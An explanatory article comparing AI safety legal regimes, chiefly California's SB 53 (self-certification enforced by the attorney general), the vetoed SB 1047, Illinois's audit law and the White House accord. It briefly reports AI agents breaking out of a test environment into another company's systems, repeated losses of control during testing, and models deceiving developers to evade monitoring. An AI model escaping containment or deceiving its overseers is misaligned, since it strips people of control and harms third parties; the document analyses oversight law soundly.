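# Self-certification and government enforcement in AI safety laws

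## Who sets the safety standard, who checks it and who punishes a breach

AI safety laws require companies building the most capable artificial intelligence systems to assess and limit the serious harm those systems could do. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and New York enacted its RAISE Act in December. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

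People in the debate disagree about who should decide whether a company has done enough to prevent harm. Any safety regime, for AI or for anything else, settles this by specifying who writes the standard, who checks that the company meets it, whether the check comes before or after the company acts, and who imposes what sanction on a company that falls short.

### Four kinds of regime

Under self-certification, a company declares that it meets the rule, usually in a document it must publish or file. It can go ahead without an outsider's approval. American carmakers self-certify under *49 USC 30115*. The law, in OpenJurist's text, requires a manufacturer to certify to the dealer at delivery that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, and bars it from issuing the certificate if it has reason to know the certificate is false.

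In third-party verification, an independent body, often paid by the company, checks whether the company meets the rule. Financial audits work this way. Management prepares the financial statements and an independent accountant examines them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *All About Auditors* (2002) explains. Others still have to write the standard and act on a bad result, since an auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion but cannot fine anyone. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, accepts this division of labour. Under its approach, law sets minimum requirements, technical standards turn them into specifications, and certifiers check companies against those specifications. It also concedes that a certificate changes little unless buyers, regulators and investors treat it as a reason to act.

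Under supervision, a company can act without prior approval, but a public body can demand information from it or inspect it at any time, and can order corrections.

Under licensing, or pre-approval, a company may not train or release a model until a public body approves. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the example of aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration first approves the design of an aircraft and its component parts, and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. If the public body is slow or short of staff, a company under licensing has to wait, while a company under supervision or self-certification can carry on.

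Three well-known American regimes and SB 53 answer the four questions like this:

| Regime | Who writes the standard | Who checks | When | Who punishes, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety | Federal government | The maker certifies; a federal agency tests samples | Certificate before sale, government tests after | The agency: investigation, pressure to recall, legal action |
| Company accounts | A private board under SEC oversight | An independent auditor | After the financial year, before the annual filing | The SEC acts against companies; a separate board disciplines auditors |
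| Prescription drugs | Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA | Before sale, and again afterwards | The FDA withholds approval, and sale without approval is illegal |
| SB 53 | The developer, on ten topics that the statute lists | The developer | Its own review at least once a year; the state acts only after a breach | California's attorney general: civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

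Few regimes are purely one type. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars, but since 1968 it has run a testing programme that buys new vehicles from dealers and sends them to contract laboratories, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of its compliance office last revised in 2013. The FDA keeps monitoring a drug for as long as it is on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*.

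Financial auditors have needed oversight of their own. After a run of accounting frauds in the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Congressional Research Service's *Private Sector* (2025) puts the board's 2025 budget at nearly $400 million. The board inspects large audit firms every year and the rest at least once every three years, according to *Audit Regulators and Cliff Hangers*, a speech on the SEC's website. Proposals for independent AI auditors should probably include a budget for similar oversight.

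Car safety and SB 53 both rely on self-certification, but they differ in who sets the standard and who checks it. A carmaker declares that it meets a standard the government wrote, and the government then buys some of the cars and crashes them. Under SB 53, an AI developer declares that it meets its own standard, and no agency has the job of testing the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared SB 53 with the New York and European rules and a bill in the US Congress, and noted that it has no independent verification mechanism. This is the case even though the Legislature's findings cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which refers to a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 does require large developers to describe how they approach the use of outside assessors and, for each new model, the extent to which outside evaluators took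 part. The text appears to let a developer comply by reporting that none did.

### A promise, a duty to publish and a duty to comply

News coverage often confuses three different things, each of which can lead a company to publish the same document on its website. Suppose a developer announces that it will test every new model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons, then releases one without testing it.

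If a company voluntarily promised to run a safety test, skipping the test does not in itself break an AI safety law. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems once they are in use, classifies the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 as voluntary, along with the scaling policies that individual companies have adopted. Enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between the parties, and it does not apply to companies that never joined.

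The developer may still have broken the law, though, if its announcement was misleading. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A promise that the developer never meant to keep could fall under that ban. The lawyers Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that what a company publishes in its SB 53 framework may also fall under general statutes such as California's False Advertising Law. Those statutes do not depend on SB 53, so they can apply to a voluntary promise as well. Under either kind of law, however, the state has to show that what the company said was false or misleading, which is often harder to prove than that it skipped a test.

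If a statute requires only that a developer publish a safety plan, the developer in the example has complied by posting its plan on its website.

A developer that skips a test promised in its safety framework breaks the law only if the law requires it to follow that framework. Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The Legislature's stated reason was that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. A duty to follow one's own framework has an obvious weakness, since a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less.

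### What a state attorney general can do

SB 53 leaves enforcement of these duties to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. According to *What Attorneys General Do*, by the National Association of Attorneys General, attorneys general advise state agencies and the legislature and represent the public interest. Their work includes consumer protection, antitrust, environmental law, charities and child support. The office therefore has a much wider remit than a specialist body such as the FDA.

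According to the National Association of Attorneys General, attorneys general represent their state and its residents as a whole and do not give legal advice to individuals. Someone harmed by an AI system can complain to the attorney general's office but cannot instruct its lawyers to sue.

Most of what the attorney general's office does to companies happens in civil court. In a criminal case, the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person or company committed a crime, and it can ask for prison. In a civil case, one party sues another and usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. If it wins, the court can order the loser to pay money or change its conduct. In most states the attorney general runs all of the state's civil legal business but is not the local prosecutor, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Civil Law*. In Alaska,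 Delaware and Rhode Island, however, the attorney general can prosecute any state crime, according to the association's *Powers and Duties*. Breaking SB 53's safety rules is a civil matter, so nobody goes to prison for it.

An attorney general often starts with an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony that the office can issue before it sues anyone. A law office with no inspectors relies on these subpoenas to gather information, but it first needs some indication of whom to ask and what to ask for.

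A civil penalty is money that a court orders a defendant to pay the state for breaking a statute. Damages go to the victim and depend on the victim's loss, but a state can seek a civil penalty even when nobody has been hurt. Statutes usually set the penalty per violation, so the way a court counts violations can matter more than the amount set for each one. A court might count one defective safety plan as a single violation, or as a separate violation for every day or every model.

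An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that defies one is in contempt of court. An injunction may be more effective than a civil penalty against a very rich company, because the company can't pay to avoid complying. SB 53's enforcement clause lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty but doesn't mention injunctions, so the office has to use other law to get one.

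California has used these tools against OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, the L.A. Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. It wants injunctions, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking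 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A private right of action lets harmed people sue under a statute without waiting for the state to act. Supporters like the larger number of possible enforcers, and companies fear it. SB 53 gives the public no such right over safety plans, since only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. It does let a small group of employees sue and ask for an injunction if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger. These are the employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents (serious events that developers must report to the state, such as a loss of control that injures someone). Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

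### What the developer knows and the state does not

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and SB 53 defines it as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its developer knows more about it than any outsider because the developer has the training data, test results and usage logs, and often runs versions that nobody outside the company has used.

Unreleased versions of a model are harder for outsiders to check. When a company sells access to a model, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so outsiders learn something regardless of what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only inside the company produces no such evidence. Governments cannot reliably tell which internal systems exist, what they can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. The internal versions may also be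 riskier, because companies often run them with fewer safeguards (some will comply with any request) and let them access private code and launch training runs.

Companies in every regulated industry know more about their products than their regulators do, but NHTSA can buy a car from a dealership. Nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must hand over trial protocols and results before and during testing. A regulator can't buy an AI model that its developer uses only internally, and SB 53 entitles the state to confidential summaries of the developer's risk assessments but not to the underlying evaluation data.

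Stronger powers to demand documents are not enough on their own. The congressional bill that Kwon and Casper examined would let regulators ask for code, data and the model itself, but regulators would first have to know which companies to investigate, which they could learn only by investigating. The OpenAI suit illustrates how much the state relies on the developer for information. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, and IBTimes UK reports that the number came from OpenAI.

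### Where people disagree

The main positions on AI safety law correspond to the four kinds of regime. Some people think developers should write their own safety plans and the attorney general should sue those who break or misdescribe them. Others would add independent auditors. A third group wants a standing regulator that can inspect and order changes without approving each model. The most demanding position is that no company should train or release a frontier model without a licence.

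The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small chance of disaster, but much of it is about three factual questions.

If companies nearly always certify truthfully, a published plan provides most of the safety of outside audits at a fraction of the cost, and auditors would mostly confirm what the companies had already reported.

Enforcement depends on whether attorneys general can detect and deter breaches. A penalty imposed after a breach deters only companies that expect to be caught and care about the consequences, and it does not help people hurt by a breach it failed to deter.

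An outside auditor paid by the company, or an agency that relies on the company's own test data, may miss the same problems a court would miss, though its review would come earlier and cost more.

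## Developers write their own safety plan and the attorney general enforces it

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the main working example of self-certification for frontier AI. Most of the statute covers what a developer must publish, report or keep on file, with very little on how safe a model must be, as its supporters intended.

### What SB 53 requires

The statute has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26-operation threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by shifting work to those stages. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A well-funded startup with a model above the threshold but little revenue would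 be in the lower tier, which has much lighter duties.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change | Large developers | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Publish a basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at release |
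| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | Large developers | Before or at release |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The California Legislature listed ten topics that a safety framework must cover. The developer has to describe how it assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies if so, and how it reviews the assessment and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the developer's use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to critical safety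 incidents, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. Finally, the developer must explain how it takes account of national and international standards, when it updates the framework, and how it makes sure that staff follow it.

On biological weapons, for example, the statute requires a large developer to explain what test result would concern it and how it would respond, but leaves both answers to the developer.

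When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report gives basic product information, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish alongside a new model.

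Release here means making the model available to third parties, so a model that only the company uses needs no transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. A developer that carried out no assessments in a given quarter would apparently have nothing to send.

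Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that term covers only very large disasters. The only category that covers near misses is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face might fit none of these categories if nobody was hurt.

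Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They have to describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They also have to keep the full text for five years, so during that time it should still exist if an attorney general suspects that a redaction hides a breach and demands to see it.

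SB 53 also relies on employees to report violations, since they may be the only people outside management who see them. A frontier developer can't punish its risk-management staff for reporting a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The same protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but not proof. The protection doesn't cover reports to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Employees in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

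### What counts as a violation

The penalty clause applies to a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires, or produces one that doesn't comply
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident as required
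- fails to comply with its own framework

The good-faith exception for statements protects only reasonable ones, so an honest but careless claim about safeguards could still be illegal. There is no such exception for breaking the framework, so a developer that skips a promised test by mistake has violated the law, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have to publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements. To punish a smaller developer, the attorney general would have to find another statute.

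The list omits several things that most people would expect a safety law to forbid, including having a weak framework. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that fails an outside biosecurity test, and a rival promises only that a senior employee will look at the results. If each then releases a model that failed the test, the first company has broken the law, but the second has complied as long as the employee looked at the results.

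SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a statement of good intentions or a document that omits one of the ten required topics would probably not qualify. But the statute has no test of whether the protocols would work.

A developer can also change its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but no official decides whether the justification is good. The 30 days appear to run from the change, which would let a developer weaken a safeguard, release a model under the new framework and publish its justification afterwards.

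SB 53 also does not penalize a developer for causing a catastrophe if the developer followed its framework, described its risks honestly and reported the incident on time. Victims and the state would have to use other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2024, California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill with a real safety standard. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and the later SB 53, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

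The biggest difference was that SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care. Developers of the largest models would have had to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A court could therefore have found a safety plan inadequate even if the developer had followed it fully. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year.

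Wiener had already given up some of the bill's enforcement provisions in August 2024, after AI companies objected. The amendments removed a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and criminal perjury liability for developers who lied to the state about their safety measures. They also barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the office could still have asked for an injunction before then.

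In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the biggest could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting.

SB 53 doesn't really answer that criticism. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test, so if anything it depends on size even more. It does change the duty of developers above the threshold, from taking reasonable care to publishing a plan and following it.

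The reasoning for that change is easier to find in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after the veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the work and published it in June 2025. They argued that policymakers lacked good evidence about frontier models and that companies held most of the evidence that existed, so the law should start by getting more information disclosed. One of their examples was the tobacco industry, whose research pointed to the dangers of smoking long before the public heard about it. They recommended public reporting, whistleblower protections, an incident reporting system and third-party evaluation.

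The Legislature included several of these principles in SB 53's findings, where it called whistleblower protections and public information-sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The experts' report gave third-party evaluation the same status, but that finding omits it and the statute doesn't require it. SB 53's supporters can fairly cite the report in support of disclosure, but it gives much weaker support for leaving out independent checks.

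### The case for letting developers write the plan

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. His press release called it legislation that "builds public trust as this emerging technology rapidly evolves" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, 2025). He also presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Supporters' first argument is that developers have the most expertise. The findings in Wiener's bill favour policies that "leverage industry expertise", and it's hard to see who else could have written the first version of these plans. A state agency setting a limit on dangerous biological capabilities would have to know what current models can do, how to measure it and which safeguards work, and in 2025 most of the people who knew that worked for the developers.

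A related argument is that the science is too young for a government standard. Regulators can specify a crash test because engineers have largely settled how to run one. AI evaluators still disagree about what their tests measure, and a test written into statute could be useless within a year or two while companies still had to run it. SB 53 lets developers change their plans as the evidence changes. It requires them to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, so their frameworks could become more uniform as those standards develop. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which developers are covered.

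The best argument for letting developers write their own safety plans is that violations can be easier to prove. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care, which would probably have meant expert witnesses arguing about unsettled science. Under SB 53, the office can compare what the developer promised with what it did. Outsiders can make the same comparison from published documents, as happened in a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This works well when a company has promised something specific, such as a named test before every release. If the company has promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the attorney general still has to argue about what was appropriate.

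Anthropic, which endorsed the bill in September 2025, argued that without a legal requirement, developers might cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with rivals, whereas a common duty to disclose puts them on equal terms. This argument is convincing for disclosure, because every large developer has to publish, but not for the content of the plans, since a company that promises less than its rivals still gains an advantage.

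Self-certification also puts little burden on developers or the state. The major developers already had frameworks, and the Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". California doesn't need a new agency, and developers don't have to wait for an official's approval before a release. If frontier models turn out to be less dangerous than people feared, the state will have given up very little. However, the burden is light mostly because the state doesn't check the developers' plans, so this argument weakens the more seriously one takes the risk.

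### The voluntary version

People who think even SB 53 goes too far can cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

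The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's commitments. Each company will run internal controls over its models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models. An internal team will check whether the controls work, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator hired by the company. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

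The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and is not a law. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing". Basu (2026) included "police yourselves" in his summary of the Accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The case for the Accord rests on responsibility and speed. The signatories stated that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and that they were committed to the controls whether or not the law required them. Companies could also start immediately, without waiting for Congress. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a significant positive step that every major American lab had accepted several layers of audit and review. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and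 industry accord*, the vice president said at the launch that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The Accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, which would make it a trial run for legislation.

The Accord goes further than SB 53 on one point, committing the companies to use an outside auditor. But it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments involves publishing them or sending them to the government. If a signatory fired its auditor after a bad report, no court could punish it under the Accord, and the public might never find out.

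California law may still give the Accord a little force. A large developer would violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements if it falsely claimed that independent auditors were checking its biosecurity controls.

### When a developer rewrites its own promise

Critics of self-written safety standards gained an example of a company lowering its own in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for handling dangerous capabilities, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month.

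SB 53 would have allowed this even if the pledge had been part of Anthropic's statutory framework. The company would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the attorney general would have had nothing to sue over. But the pledge was probably never enforceable under SB 53, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for the California law that described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company might understandably separate the promises it can be fined for breaking from its more ambitious ones. But that weakens the argument that SB 53 turns published promises into enforceable ones, because the developer also chooses which promises to put in the enforceable document.

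Defenders of self-certification can reasonably reply that plans ought to change as developers learn more, and that making every promise permanent would discourage companies from making any. The change was also public, and journalists reported it within days, so customers, employees and legislators could react. Under SB 53, a developer that gave a false reason for changing its framework would risk violating the ban on misleading statements, so its published reason should bear at least some relation to the real one.

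These replies are more convincing for some promises than for others. If a developer replaces an outdated test with a better one, a public explanation is probably enough. But a company that keeps a promise to pause could lose its position in the market, and Anthropic's new condition about competitors addresses that risk. Publishing an explanation doesn't remove the competitive pressure. A rule that bound every developer would, at least among those within the state's reach, but SB 53 has no such rule. Self-certification therefore seems least reliable for promises like the one to pause, which would matter most in an emergency.

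### The constitutional challenge to compelled disclosure

Companies object that the state can't force them to publish this material. The test case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the sources of the datasets and whether they include personal information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in December 2025 to block the law. The company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

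xAI makes three claims. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and that the law is too vague to follow. Its third claim matters most for SB 53: that California is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

The outcome depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Few laws survive that test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. California argues for a still more lenient test, which courts apply when a business must disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its product.

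Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would, and thought further litigation might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he was less impressed by the trade-secret claim, which he found "generalized" and "abstract". OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their own summaries without suing.

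xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and brought up recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug pricing and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers still have to post the summaries in the meantime, and the appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for California would leave the underlying questions open.

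xAI does have a precedent on its side. In an earlier case against Bonta, X Corp., Musk's social media company, challenged a California law that made platforms report how they moderate categories of content that the state had specified. The Ninth Circuit held that those reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, according to a case summary on Midpage, a legal research site.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could reach the transparency provisions in SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 is better protected than AB 2013 against the trade-secret claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets before publishing, which Sokhansanj (2026) calls a "safety valve" in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

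SB 53 may be more vulnerable to the free-speech claim than the dataset disclosure law, and redactions don't help much with that claim. The source of a dataset is a fact, whereas a safety framework has to state what the company considers a catastrophic risk and what it thinks should be done about it, which looks more like the moderation policies in the X Corp. case. The consumer-choice argument that persuaded Bernal also applies less well to SB 53, which exists mainly to protect people who may never use the model. On the other hand, California has a stronger interest in preventing mass casualties than in helping people choose a chatbot, and SB 53 lets the developer decide what its framework says. The confidential summaries of internal risks should be easier to defend than anything the developer has to publish.

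Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes the suit, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". A win for xAI would damage self-certification more than most other kinds of regulation. An inspector can work from documents the public never sees, but under SB 53 the attorney general enforces a published plan. If California could no longer require developers to publish one, they could avoid most of the law by not publishing.

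## Independent auditors check the developer

Supporters of independent audits generally accept that developers will write their own safety plans, at least for now. But they think a developer's claim that it followed its plan, or that the plan was good enough, should carry little weight until an outside body has tested it.

Illinois was the first state to require such audits. California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, and a bill in Congress would make private verifiers part of a national system.

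### Three things an auditor might certify

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above a set limit.

An auditor could check whether the developer followed the framework. It would read the test logs, interview the staff who approved the release and confirm that the score was under the limit. The auditor would need good access to records but little knowledge of biology, since the framework defines what counts as a pass.

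A more ambitious audit would assess whether the framework is adequate, since the test might be too easy or the limit too high. The auditor would need to form an opinion on unsettled science, and someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The most ambitious audit would certify that the model is safe. The auditor would have to test the model itself and be confident that the tests would have revealed any dangerous ability. A developer could fully follow a sound framework and still release a dangerous model, because the model could have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

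A developer can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A company that promises very little could pass a compliance audit every year with a framework that no biosecurity expert would approve.

### Illinois requires a yearly compliance audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that the rest of the act closely follows the California and New York laws.

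The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines by the same $500 million revenue test as SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The developer chooses and hires the auditor. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must also keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. The act also sets rules on the auditor's access, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

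The copy of the auditor's report that goes to the attorney general may be the most useful part. Unlike California's attorney general, the office will get an independent account every year of whether each large developer followed its plan.

But Illinois requires only the first kind of audit, so a developer can still reduce its obligations by promising less, as in California. The audit might even encourage developers to make vaguer promises, since an auditor will struggle to show that they broke vague ones.

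### California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

Two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Both bills changed a great deal before then, so descriptions of earlier versions can be misleading.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count.

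Getting onto the register looks easy. An auditor pays a fee, lists its certifications and describes its methods, but sits no exam, and the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The rules on conduct are stricter:

- The auditor can't have a financial or business relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although ordinary fees are fine.
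- It can't audit a system that it helped to design or run.
- It can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the thing under audit.
- Individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with the client, or accept one, during the audit.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted text omits that restriction, so an auditor could apparently take such a job immediately after the audit.

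The act gives auditors no right of access to a company's systems, but they must report any important gaps in what they saw. The report goes to the client, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it. If an auditor breaks the rules, the Government Operations Agency can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general, but the act sets no fine of its own. Licensed accountants can follow their professional standards instead of some of these rules, and complaints about accountants go to the state accountancy board.

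SB 813 covers a more select group called independent verification organisations, which are auditors the agency has designated as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for withdrawing it. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI safety and let auditors check systems against an "advanced safety standard", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes neither. It also states that companies don't have to hire a verification organisation to develop or run an AI system in California. The act requires these organisations to report each year on their methods and funding,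 but not to publish their findings about the companies they assess.

California has therefore written rules for auditors, but a large frontier AI developer can for now comply with SB 53 and both new laws without an independent audit. The rules could be useful preparation. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, expects other states to follow California's lead next year.

### The proposals in Congress

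In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire verification organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. These organisations would have checked whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate, according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft.

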